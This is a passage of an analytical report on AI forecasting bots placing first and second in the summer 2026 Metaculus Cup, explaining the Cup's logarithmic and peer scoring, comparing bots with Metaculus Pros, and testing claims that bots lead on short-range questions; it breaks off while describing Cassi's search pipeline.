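# Short-range and long-range questions in AI's 2026 Metaculus Cup win

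## How does the Metaculus Cup work, and how are its forecasts scored?

The Metaculus Cup is a public forecasting tournament. Entrants give probabilities for questions about current events, such as elections, wars, prices and sport. Once the outcomes are known, they earn points based on how their probabilities compare with everyone else's. Metaculus, the website that runs the tournament, began as a project of the scientists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and now collects forecasts from thousands of people. Unlike a betting market, it asks users for probabilities directly. It combines them into the Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

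In September 2026, news outlets reported that an AI system had won a season of the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that AI systems were strongest on short-term questions while the best people still led on long-range ones. By November, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) had cited the Cup in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence that AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on traditional questions. How much a Cup win can prove depends on the Cup's questions and scoring method.

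### A season of questions

Metaculus runs three seasons of the Cup a year, in spring, summer and autumn, each about four months long. According to Metaculus, the current season runs from 28 August 2026 to 1 January 2027 and has a prize pool of $5,000. New questions open every Monday, usually about four at a time, and the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* puts the total at about fifty a season.

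Entry is free, and beginners compete alongside veterans. Bots, which are programs that use language models to research questions and submit forecasts without a person's help, may also enter. The leaderboard ranks them with people, but Metaculus's general competition rules bar them from winning prizes. The same rules let people use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions, so a person's ranking may partly reflect AI help.

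The questions are mainly yes-or-no, multiple-choice or numerical. A yes-or-no question from the summer 2025 Cup asked whether Revolut, a financial technology company, would have the restrictions on its UK banking licence lifted before 26 July 2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a separate contest for bots that included the other two kinds. One multiple-choice question asked where March 2026 would stand in the US weather agency's ranking of the warmest Marches on record, with four options from "warmest" to "outside top 10"; the answer was second or third. A numerical question asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, and the answer was $4.103 a gallon. On a numerical question, the forecaster gives a probability distribution, and the score depends on how much probability it places at the true value.

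Metaculus staff decide each question's outcome using criteria written in advance, a step called resolution. They throw out questions whose answer remains unclear or whose wording proves flawed, which then don't count toward anyone's score.

The Metaculus Cup ranks its entrants after four months, so it can use only questions that resolve by then. Metaculus advertised the summer 2025 season with four sample questions that met this limit: the Revolut question, who would win that year's Tour de France, what spending target NATO would agree at its 2025 summit, and whether Norway would announce a replacement design for a class of frigates before September. Replacing a class of warships takes many years, but the frigate question fit because it covered only one announcement within one summer. Short deadlines were part of the design from the start, since Metaculus promised "quick-resolving questions"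 when it invited people to the Cup's predecessor, the Quarterly Cup.

### Logarithmic score, Brier score and calibration

All scoring on Metaculus is based on the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 100% on the true outcome scores 0, 80% scores −0.22, and 20% scores −1.61. A forecast of 0% would score minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts yes-or-no forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%.

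Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die roll to explain why the score is logarithmic. If the score were simply the probability given to the outcome, someone who knows that a six has a one-in-six chance would average 0.72 by forecasting 17% and 0.80 by forecasting 5%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, the 17% forecast does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for the 5% forecast. Statisticians call such a rule proper, meaning that over many questions nobody can do better than by stating what they believe.

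Much of the research outside Metaculus uses the Brier score, which is also proper. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The logarithmic rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier rule. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% has a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 99.9% has 0.998, which is almost the same. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic rule because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences, where the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance matters a great deal.

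Calibration is a separate measure. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the events to which they give an 80% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Good calibration is desirable, but it can be achieved without knowing anything about the subjects. In the spring 2026 bot contest, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who answered 33% to every one of them would have had perfect calibration.

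### The peer score

Logarithmic and Brier scores are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. The Cup therefore uses a peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question.

Take a yes-or-no question, and let p be the probability that one forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who said 80% has p = 0.8 if the event happens and p = 0.2 if it does not. Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N be the probabilities that the N other forecasters gave to that same outcome. Subtract each of their logarithmic scores from the first forecaster's, average the N differences, and multiply by 100:

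peer score = 100 × (1/N) × Σ (ln p − ln pᵢ)

Since ln p is the same in every term, it comes out of the sum:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pᵢ)

This agrees with the formula in the April 2024 version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, which also gives an equivalent form, 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of p to the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities. The peer scores of all participants on a question add up to zero.

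Suppose a forecaster says 80% while everyone else says 60%. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about +29. If it doesn't, the relevant probabilities are 20% and 40%, and the score is 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about −69. The loss is larger because going from 60% to 80% raises the probability of Yes by only a third but cuts the probability of No in half. The forecaster scores above zero on average only if the event's real chance is above about 71%, so being right that 60% is too low isn't enough.

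A participant's tournament rank depends on the sum of these scores over all questions. Skipped questions score zero, and some questions that overlap heavily with others carry less weight. A participant who averages 10 points on fifty questions (500 in total) therefore ranks above one who averages 20 on twenty (400). *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), reproduces the summer 2026 leaderboard as of 20 August, when first place had 661 points and fifth place had 533.

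Because scores are summed, the official size of the field is also misleading. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a survey of eleven analyses, lists 551 participants in summer 2025, 539 in autumn 2025 and 1,130 in spring 2026, but only 51, 42 and 54 of them, respectively, forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. One of Metaculus' in-house bots finished 33rd in spring 2026 by either count, which is in the top 3% of the 1,130 but in the bottom half of the 54.

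### Why timing matters

The calculation above gives the score at a single moment. A Cup score is the average over every moment from a question's opening to its scheduled close, with zero for the time before a forecaster's first forecast. An example in the Metaculus FAQ confirms the arithmetic. On the first day of a five-day question, one person forecasts 80% and another forecasts 60%. The event later happens, and the first person earns 6 points for that day, which is 29 divided by five, rounded.

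So someone who arrives halfway through with the same 80%, against a crowd that stays at 60% throughout, gets half of everything:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average if the true chance is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from the opening | +28.8 | −69.3 | +9.2 |
| Arrives halfway | +14.4 | −34.7 | +4.6 |

Waiting halves the possible loss too, but a forecaster who expects to beat the crowd gives up half the expected gain by coming late.

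Updating helps a score for the same reason. Suppose news arrives at the halfway point, the crowd jumps from 60% to 95%, and the event then happens. A forecaster who moves from 80% to 95% at once keeps the +14.4 from the first half and adds nothing in the second. One who stays at 80% loses about 8.6 points in the second half and ends with about +5.8. Forgetting a question can also lower a score, because by default Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's life unless its owner confirms it. If the crowd stayed at 60% throughout, a person who entered 80% on the first day and never came back would get about 3 points instead of 29. A Cup score is therefore partly a measure of diligence, which favors a program that reruns every morning.

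When a question ends early, the remaining time counts as zero. If the event happens a quarter of the way through, our forecaster gets about 7 points instead of 29. Without this rule, people could game any question of the form "Will it happen before a certain date?", because such a question can end early only with a Yes. They could forecast nearly 100% at first, get the full score if the event happened soon, and switch to an honest forecast later if it didn't.

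The crowd's forecast, called the Community Prediction, beats most individual forecasters, so Metaculus hides it for a while after a question opens to stop people from copying it. After that, anyone can see it, and Metaculus advises Cup entrants to consult it. Metaculus leaves bots out of the calculation by default.

A spot score uses the same formula but counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, usually when the Community Prediction appears. Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), a numerical question about the summer 2025 Cup, opened on 23 June and closed on 23 August. Its spot score depended only on the forecast standing on 28 June, five days after opening, while its time-averaged score depended on keeping the forecast up to date over the full two months.

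The head-to-head score is a spot score that compares two forecasters or teams. It equals 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of one side's probability to the other's, so zero means they were equally accurate. Metaculus uses it in its separate contests between bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots finished the latest contest 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

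### Bots, scaffolds, Pros and superforecasters

The defining condition of Metaculus' bot contests is "No human in the loop". Most bots use a commercially available model, such as GPT or Claude. The bot's maker adds the scaffold, which is the code and prompts that make the model search for news, reason in steps and combine several attempts. Metaculus' in-house bots have a simple scaffold that runs an internet search and gives the model the results with a prompt of about thirty lines. The prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one way each answer could come about, and to keep in mind that the world mostly changes slowly. The program does this five times and submits a combination of the answers. Commercial scaffolds are more elaborate and may use several subordinate agents to research parts of a question.

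Two groups of human forecasters, Pros and superforecasters, serve as the standard of excellence. Metaculus pays Pro forecasters to forecast for clients and to act as a human benchmark. It picks them for their scores and clearly written reasoning, and asks for at least a year's experience and 75 resolved questions. In July 2026 Metaculus stated that every current Pro had at least 176 resolved questions, and the median Pro more than 900. Superforecasters are people whose results placed them among the most accurate in the tournaments begun by the political scientist Philip Tetlock's research group, or in successors to those tournaments. Some writers use the word loosely for any excellent forecaster, or even for a bot, so it is worth checking which people a given study recruited.

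### Short-range and long-range

A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and when the question resolves. On a four-month Cup question, the horizon is four months on the first day and a few hours on the last. The time-averaged score gives each day equal weight, so even the longest Cup questions test a good deal of very short-range forecasting.

There is no standard line between short-range and long-range questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, for instance, counts a war "in the next year" among the ordinary questions on which superforecasters have a thorough record, and reserves its doubts for questions such as the effect of mass immigration over many decades. In this report, a short-range question resolves within about four months, the length of a Cup season, and a long-range question resolves a year or more after the forecast. By that definition the Cup has no long-range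 questions, so winning it, even every season, would not show how well a bot forecasts two years ahead.

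## What happened in the summer 2026 Cup, and what was reported?

AI systems took the first two places in the summer 2026 Cup, and the best human came third. One of the two systems belonged to Mantic, a London startup. On 24 November, Mantic wrote in Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) that the two systems had outperformed "all 600+ human forecasters" in the Cup, and that this was a first.

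An AI system won the Cup, but which of the two won is less certain. Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), a Russian-language article, names Mantic as the winner over 676 people on about sixty questions. But an AI agent wrote the article, and its title calls all 676 people superforecasters, although anyone can enter the Cup. Mantic said only that it was one of two, though it would have had every reason to announce an outright win.

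The bots also faced fewer than 676 serious human competitors. If about the same share of entrants forecast on most of the questions as in the previous three seasons, there were between 30 and 60.

### The standings on 20 August

Mantic gave neither its final score nor its lead over the best human. The most detailed standings come from de Neufville, who copied the top of the leaderboard with about two weeks of the season left:

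| Place | Entrant | | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laertes | bot | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | human | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | human | 587.6 |
| 4 | Cassi | bot | 556.7 |
| 5 | Mantic | bot | 533.0 |

Bots held five of the top ten places that day. Mantic was 88 points behind Ben Shindel, the leading human, and 128 behind Laertes, so it must have climbed at least three places before the end. Laertes is the most likely candidate for the other system that beat everyone, since it was already in the lead, but Mantic did not name that system, and Cassi was also close enough to have done it.

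A late climb of that size is quite possible under the Cup's scoring. If Mantic gave 75% to the eventual outcome throughout one question's life and Shindel gave it 30%, that difference alone would be worth 100 × ln(0.75/0.30), or about 92 points. Seven questions on which they gave the eventual outcome 80% and 70% would be worth about 93. A question about whether something will happen before September may not settle until the last days of the season, so the rankings can change a good deal at the end.

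### What forecasters had expected

In July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that one would win a season before 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten. Events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so the win doesn't show that the forecast was bad. But the same crowd had underestimated bots before. Ahead of the summer 2025 Cup, forecasters expected the best bot to score 40% of the top humans' average, and Mantic scored over 80%, according to a *TIME* report quoted by the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2025).

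Astral Codex Ten made its own estimate in July by extending the trend in Metaculus' results for ordinary models and adding nine months of progress to account for the advantage of a specialized scaffold. By this estimate, the best bots were at about 31 points on Metaculus' scale, compared with 36 for the Pros, and would reach parity in about six months. Several people in the field thought the nine-month allowance was out of date and too small. A few top human forecasters said they were no longer confident of beating the bots.

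The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued that much of the error in forecasting comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams with simple automated tools. The Cup result counts somewhat against their prediction, but the Cup ranks individuals, many of them untrained, and a narrow win over the best of them would be compatible with a limit just above human level.

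### Who made the bots

Toby Shevlane, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mantic with Ben Day, who has a doctorate in machine learning from Cambridge. Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reported that the company launched publicly in August 2025 with $4 million from investors. Its system divides a question among several AI agents, which look for historical parallels, read the news and challenge the draft answer. On 18 September 2026, shortly after the Cup ended, Mantic announced another $25 million in funding. Eclibra lists Thinking Machines among the investors, so the company that published Mantic's account of its success also has a financial stake in Mantic.

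Preseen, another forecasting company, had the best bot of the previous season. Its founder told Astral Codex Ten that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Its bot also beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance. De Neufville, who views AI forecasters favorably, works with Preseen, which is a possible conflict of interest.

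Cassi is also a commercial system. In *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, edflahavan groups it with Mantic as on a par with, or very close to, the best human forecasters. Laertes is more obscure, and de Neufville's post lists it as a bot without naming its maker, although it had already made the top ten in spring.

### The bots' record in earlier Cups

Mantic's eighth place in summer 2025 was the first result to attract much notice. "It's actually kind of mind blowing," Shevlane told *TIME* that September. The best bot then moved up every season:

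| Season | Best bot | Its place | A Metaculus in-house bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Mantic | 8th | 37th |
| Autumn 2025 | Mantic | 4th | 23rd |
| Spring 2026 | Preseen | 3rd | 33rd |
| Summer 2026 | Mantic and one other | 1st and 2nd | – |

The last column shows bots with the simple scaffold described earlier, which ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in both 2025 seasons and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in spring 2026. The specialized bots finished 19 to 30 places above them. In November, Alexander estimated that specialized forecasters were only about six months ahead of general models like ChatGPT and Claude, and he expected the general models to match top humans by the end of the year.

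Rankings from a single season are noisy. The in-house bot rose 14 places between summer and autumn 2025 while running the same model. Preseen's bot, third in spring 2026, was 40th by July. Only two people from the spring top ten, Shindel and MarcosO, were in the top ten again at that point in the summer, along with two bots, Mantic and Laertes. The best bot's steady rise is therefore better evidence of progress than any one bot's place in a single season, though the best bot will also tend to rank higher as more companies enter. The autumn 2026 Cup has no winner yet.

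### The Pros in the same summer

Metaculus ran its separate contest for bots over almost the same months, starting on 18 May, and the best human forecasters stayed ahead of the bots there. The team scores were nearly level, but in Wilson's individual ranking of bots and Pros, four of the ten Pros beat every bot. Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

Two bots beat every human in the Cup, but four humans beat every bot in the bot contest. Different people competed in the two contests, and some of the strongest forecasters may not have entered the Cup. The bot contest also uses spot scores, which largely remove the advantage a program gets in the Cup from checking the news every day. Either difference, or luck, could explain why the results differed.

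De Neufville had urged similar caution before the Cup ended, calling the bots' tournament placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but by August 2026 thought they were close.

### What the reports said about short and long range

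*The Economist* reported on 16 September that AI now beats some of the best human forecasters, and both Mantic and Alexander cite that article for the Cup result. The phrase "some of the best" fits both the Cup and the contest with the Pros. The September reports also claimed that AI was strongest at short range while top people still led at long range. That claim is harder to connect to any Cup data, because Mantic, de Neufville and Alexander don't break the Cup scores down by horizon. Even such a breakdown could only compare questions a few days from their answers with questions a few months from them.

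Writers who did discuss more distant questions relied on other evidence, and most of them claimed less. Astral Codex Ten wrote in July that "we have less data" on how AI forecasters handle long-term, society-wide and very strange events. The same post compared bots and humans by subject, and judged bots perhaps very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better in everything else.

Eclibra's article separates questions by how far ahead they look, and its wording comes closest to the reported split. It says that independent measurements confirm parity between AI and people on short questions but not on long ones. The measurements come from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, in which the longest questions look one year ahead. The article uses "long" to mean something like ten years, so ForecastBench cannot show whether people lead at that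 range. The evidence supports only the claim that parity is unconfirmed. The article adds that AI models still do worse than the consensus on heavily traded prediction markets, but that compares them with a crowd of traders and has no particular connection to long horizons.

In the November post, Alexander asks how far the bots' success on traditional questions carries over to other kinds, beginning with conditional ones, such as how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. People at the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these, but they had no up-to-date measurement and were working on one. A conditional question can be about next month, so this doesn't show that people lead at long range either.

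The forecasting companies already make forecasts well beyond the range of the Cup. Preseen has published one on whether the NASDAQ will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030. In the same post that mentions the Cup win, Mantic presents 100,000 forecasts of the 2027 revenue and earnings per share of every company in the S&P 500. The forecasts cover fifty scenarios, such as geopolitical or economic shocks. For each company and scenario, the agent forecasts both figures twice, once assuming the scenario happens and once assuming it doesn't. Full-year results for 2027 will mostly arrive in early 2028, and only the forecast in each pair whose assumption came true can be checked against them.

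Thinking Machines and Mantic did test the agent that produced them, on 200 numerical questions it had not seen in training. It was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost. But every forecast was made after 15 September 2026 and the results were published on 24 November, so no question could have had a horizon longer than ten weeks.

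## How strong is the evidence that bots lead on short-range questions?

There is strong evidence that the best bots have caught up with the best people on short-range questions, but only weak evidence that the bots are now better. The case for a lead rests mainly on the Cup, but the Cup has too few questions to distinguish forecasters of similar skill, and its scoring favors programs that check the news all day. When Metaculus compares bots with its Pros on identical questions, the Pros do as well as the bots or slightly better.

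### Luck in the Cup

A score on one question depends on how close the forecast was to the event's real chance and on whether the event happened, which no forecaster controls. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, separates these two effects algebraically and asks how a tournament can tell a skilled winner from a lucky one. Luck averages out over enough questions, but fifty or sixty are too few.

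Suppose every question in a fifty-question Cup has a real chance of 70%. One forecaster knows this and says 70% each time, while a rival says 60%. When the event happens, the better forecaster gains 100 × ln(0.7/0.6), or 15.42 points, on the rival. When it doesn't, the better forecaster loses 28.77. The lead averages 2.16 points per question, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a single result from the average) of about 20. Over fifty questions, the average lead grows to 108 points and the standard deviation to 143. The better forecaster therefore finishes ahead only about 77% of the time, even though the rival is off by ten percentage points on every question.

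A large field makes luck matter more. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate never won. The best forecasters give nearly the same probabilities, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters' scores are more spread out. Most of them do worse, but a few do better because their errors happen to be in the direction of what occurs.

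In another run, the best contestants were typically off by 15 points and the worst by 45. The better contestants then won more often, though still less often than one might expect. Aldous concludes that winning is strong evidence of superior ability only if the better forecasters are not reliably close to the true probabilities.

The effect is probably milder in the Cup. Aldous assumed that contestants make independent errors, but calls this unrealistic, since people who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Cup entrants can also see the Community Prediction, which makes their forecasts more alike. The simulation also used squared-error scoring, which penalizes wild forecasts less than the Cup's logarithmic rule does. On the other hand, the Cup has only about half as many questions as the simulated tournaments.

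Real results are noisy too. In the spring 2026 bot contest, Metaculus could not clearly separate any of the top ten bots after 297 questions. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 points, and each had a 95% confidence interval (the range of true averages reasonably compatible with the results) about 8.5 points wide. With fifty questions, those intervals would be about 21 points wide. In the summer Cup standings of 20 August, first and fifth place were 128 points apart, or only two or three points per question.

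Five of the top ten entrants that day were bots, so bots also had several chances to produce a winner. If all ten were equally good and chance alone decided their order, some bot would win half the time, though any particular bot would win only 10% of the time. Bots would take both of the first two places 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). People had several chances as well, so this doesn't suggest that the bots were worse. But bots that were only as good as the leading humans would produce a result like this summer's fairly often.

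Rankings can also tempt entrants away from honest forecasts. MacKay points out that in a winner-takes-all tournament, people just behind the leader do well to gamble by exaggerating their last few forecasts. MacKay once protected a late lead in a university football tournament by switching to cautious probabilities close to the bookmakers'. The Cup isn't winner-takes-all, because Metaculus divides the prize money according to the square of each entrant's total score. But bots can't win that money, and a company gains far more publicity from first place than from fifth. A bot that runs the same program on every question doesn't adjust its forecasts to the standings, so its maker would have to intervene to act on that incentive.

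### What constant updating is worth

The Cup's time-averaged scoring rewards entrants who react to news quickly, even if they are no better at judging what it means. The gain from reacting quickly is easy to estimate.

Suppose a question is open for sixty days, and news raises the well-informed probability from 60% to 95%. A forecaster who stays at 60% scores 46 points less than one who moves to 95% if the event happens, and 208 points more if it doesn't. With a real chance of 95%, the average loss is 0.95 × 46 − 0.05 × 208, or about 33 points, if the delay lasts all sixty days. Each day of delay loses one-sixtieth of that, about 0.55 points.

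A person who reacts two days later than a bot therefore loses about 1.1 points on the question. If every question in a fifty-question season had one such piece of news, the loss would total about 55 points. On 20 August, 40 points separated Laertes, the leading bot, from Ben Shindel, the leading human. Many questions never have news that large, but some have it more than once, and on a question open for only ten days, each day of delay loses six times as many points.

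Bots can monitor sources that few people would read every day. For one Cup question, according to de Neufville, Preseen's agent followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel schedule. This monitoring is useful to anyone who wants current probabilities. But a bot could win the Cup this way without forecasting any better than a person who had read the same news.

Metaculus has looked at scoring methods that would not require frequent updates. It says that scoring a single forecast works well when everyone forecasts at the same time, and its contests between bots and Pros are close to that.

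### The contests between bots and Pros

In the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, Metaculus's name for these contests, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions. All were about events due to resolve between January and May, so every question was short-range. A new question opened every two hours and stayed open for an hour and a half, and only each bot's forecast at closing time counted.

Ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' questions, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's list. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast at the end of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

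Metaculus compared the ten Pros with a team of ten bots, which it picked by their scores on the questions the Pros did not answer. Picking them by their scores on the shared questions would have favored bots that got lucky there and made the team look better than it was. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions on numerical questions. Mantic and Laertes were both on the spring bot team.

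The scores below are the bot team's head-to-head scores against the Pros, in points per question:

| Contest | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

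A score of −20.03 means that when the Pros gave a 60% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots typically gave it about 49%. With a score of −0.26, the bots would have given it 59.8%.

The bots' improvement is real. Metaculus saw no clear trend in the first four contests and noted that the bots' true score might have been about −15 throughout. But between April–June 2025 and spring 2026, their score rose by 18.8 points. Chance would almost never produce a rise that large, because it is about four times the standard error of the change (the typical size of the error that chance introduces).

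The summer result doesn't show whether the bots have drawn ahead. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally accurate teams would finish at least 0.26 points apart 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that the teams are equal. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the summer interval in the table, so either team could have been about six points better. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is less precise.

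Combining the two 2026 contests, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a score of about −1.0, with an interval of about −4.1 to 2.1. The bots may be slightly ahead, but a lead of much more than two points is unlikely. A two-point lead would mean giving about 61% to outcomes that the Pros put at 60%.

In the spring contest, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. If each question had been a coin toss, a count that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. The bots nearly made up the difference because many of their wins were larger. Still, the count doesn't prove that the Pros were more accurate, since a bolder forecaster can win most questions by a little and lose a few by a lot. For example, a forecaster who says 95% beats one who says 90% by 5 points if the event happens, but loses by 69 if it doesn't. If the real chance is about 93%, the two score the same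 on average, yet the bolder one wins about 93% of the questions.

The bots led by 3.47 points on numerical questions in spring, but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. There were only 27 numerical questions, so the lead is about one standard error even if scores on them varied no more than scores on the other questions. Metaculus advises readers not to give these breakdowns much credence. A year earlier, the bots had trailed on all three types, including by 23.2 points on numerical questions.

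### Why the Pros do better as individuals

The Pros' advantage is clearer in the individual rankings. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four still did in summer, when the two teams were nearly tied.

These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison because they order many forecasters, any of whom could be misplaced by luck. The best Pro in spring averaged 25.3 points and the best bot 20.5, but their intervals overlapped. The rankings also don't strictly compare individuals, because a Pro could read nine colleagues' forecasts and comments before settling on a number, whereas each bot saw none of the other competitors' forecasts. Pooling forecasts usually improves them, and the Pros had partly pooled theirs before Metaculus calculated anything.

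That would explain how Pros can lead as individuals while the teams finish level. Combining ten bots should help more than combining ten people who have already discussed their forecasts with each other. The spring results fit this explanation. Against the Pro team, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Metaculus hasn't tested the explanation by having some Pros forecast alone.

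Adding more bots to a team helps only if they are good. In summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten.

### How bots can win the Cup without beating the Pros

The summer Cup and the summer contest with the Pros overlapped, so a sudden improvement in AI can't explain why bots came first in one but not the other. Some of the remaining explanations have more evidence than others.

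The human opponents in FutureEval and the Cup were different. FutureEval's results confirm that the Pros are hard to beat, but not that they would have beaten Mantic in the Cup. To test that, the same people would have to enter both contests. MacKay warns that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events, so Mantic's Cup score isn't directly comparable to a Pro's FutureEval score.

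Most people in the Cup also skip many questions, whereas each Pro answered at least 96 of the 99 in spring. In that contest, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, more than six of the ten Pros, but finished 15th on total score because it answered only 71 questions. Skipping is unlikely to explain the bots' margin over the best humans in the Cup, though, since nobody gets near the top without answering most of the questions.

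Updating is a more plausible explanation for that margin. By the calculation above, reacting sooner could be worth more than the gap at the top of the August leaderboard, though this is only an estimate. Metaculus could test this explanation by ranking the same Cup entrants by spot score. If the bots fell several places, much of their success would be due to updating.

FutureEval doesn't remove this advantage completely. A Pro who answers on the first day and doesn't return may miss up to three days of news that the bots can use. But the Pros have far more time to think.

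Luck could account for the whole difference, since a bot's rank can change considerably with the set of questions. In the spring bot contest, Mantic came fourth among the bots on all 297 questions. On the 99 that the Pros also answered, it came ninth among the bots and 19th overall, behind all ten Pros. Laertes earned a place on the spring bot team but missed the top twenty on the shared questions. After the spring Cup, when the best bot came third, Astral Codex Ten called humans and bots "in a statistical dead heat." That description also fits the summer Cup, when the best human came third.

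### What one season can show about horizon

The reported split holds only if bots' advantage over people was larger on short-range questions than on long-range ones. An overall lead in the Cup, even if they had one, would not show this. The spring results give an idea of how large the difference would have to be for one season to detect it.

The spring 95% interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, or 3.62 points on either side of the average. That distance is about 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error is 3.62/1.98, or about 1.83 points. A standard error is the spread of individual results divided by the square root of their number, so with 99 questions the spread is 1.83 × √99, or about 18 points.

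Now suppose that a Cup has 25 nearer questions and 25 later ones, and that the gap between bots and people varies from question to question by the same 18 points. The average gap in each group has a standard error of 18/√25, or 3.6 points. The difference between the two averages has a larger one, because both contain errors:

standard error of the difference = √(3.6² + 3.6²) ≈ 5.1 points

Researchers usually want a test to have at most a 5% chance of a false positive and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To meet that standard here, the true difference would have to be at least about 14 points (2.8 standard errors). The Pros' entire lead over the bots was smaller than that in both 2024 contests.

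If the reported split held within the Cup, with bots 5 points ahead on the nearer questions and 5 points behind on the later ones, it would be important, but we would detect it from one season's data only about half the time.

The minimum detectable difference of 14 points is optimistic because spring 2026 had an unusually small spread. The April–June 2025 interval implies a spread of about 42 points, which would raise the smallest difference that one Cup could reliably detect to about 33 points. The summer 2026 result implies a spread of about 32 if the number of questions was again close to 100, which would raise it to about 25. The spring figure is also optimistic because it comes from two teams, whose medians smooth out individual mistakes, while the Cup ranks single entrants.

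Comparing early and late forecasts on the same fifty questions would lower the detectable difference to about 10 points if scores are as spread out as in spring, or lower still if the side that leads early on a question usually leads late as well. Splitting the 99 spring questions that bots and Pros shared could also detect a difference of about 10 points. Another advantage of FutureEval is that it counts only one forecast from each entrant on each question, so every score has a single, known horizon.

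Reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 200 short-range and 200 long-range questions, or eight Cups of fifty questions each. At three Cups a year, that is almost three years of results. Bot makers switch models and rewrite prompts even mid-season, so the bots in the last Cup would be very different from those in the first.

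## What do AI forecasters do well on questions that resolve soon?

AI forecasters are good at finding existing information about a question, and they run cheaply enough to start again every day. Of the methods bot makers recommend, search and a strong reasoning model have the best evidence behind them. The evidence for others, such as explicit base rates and carefully tuned prompts, is mixed.

Laertes won the summer Cup with 1,098.5 points, according to standings that FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds forecasting agents, took from Metaculus after the season. FutureSearch's own bot scored 1,021.5 and finished behind two people, so the best human was within 77 points of Laertes. Mantic and Cassi have both published descriptions of their methods.

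### One question, step by step

The spring 2026 bot contest asked whether OpenAI would file an S-1 before 15 March 2026. An S-1 is the form a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, described Cassi's pipeline in January 2026. The S-1 question is used here as an example of how each step works, and the details about OpenAI are only illustrations.

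A language model first splits the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. The smaller questions include whether OpenAI has hired banks for a share sale, whether its executives have named a date, how long companies usually take between hiring banks and filing, and whether a confidential draft would count under the question's rules or only a public filing.

The program then sends the queries to Tavily, a search service, and filters the results by relevance and date. An old article in which an executive rules out a share sale is relevant, but last week's news may have made it outdated.

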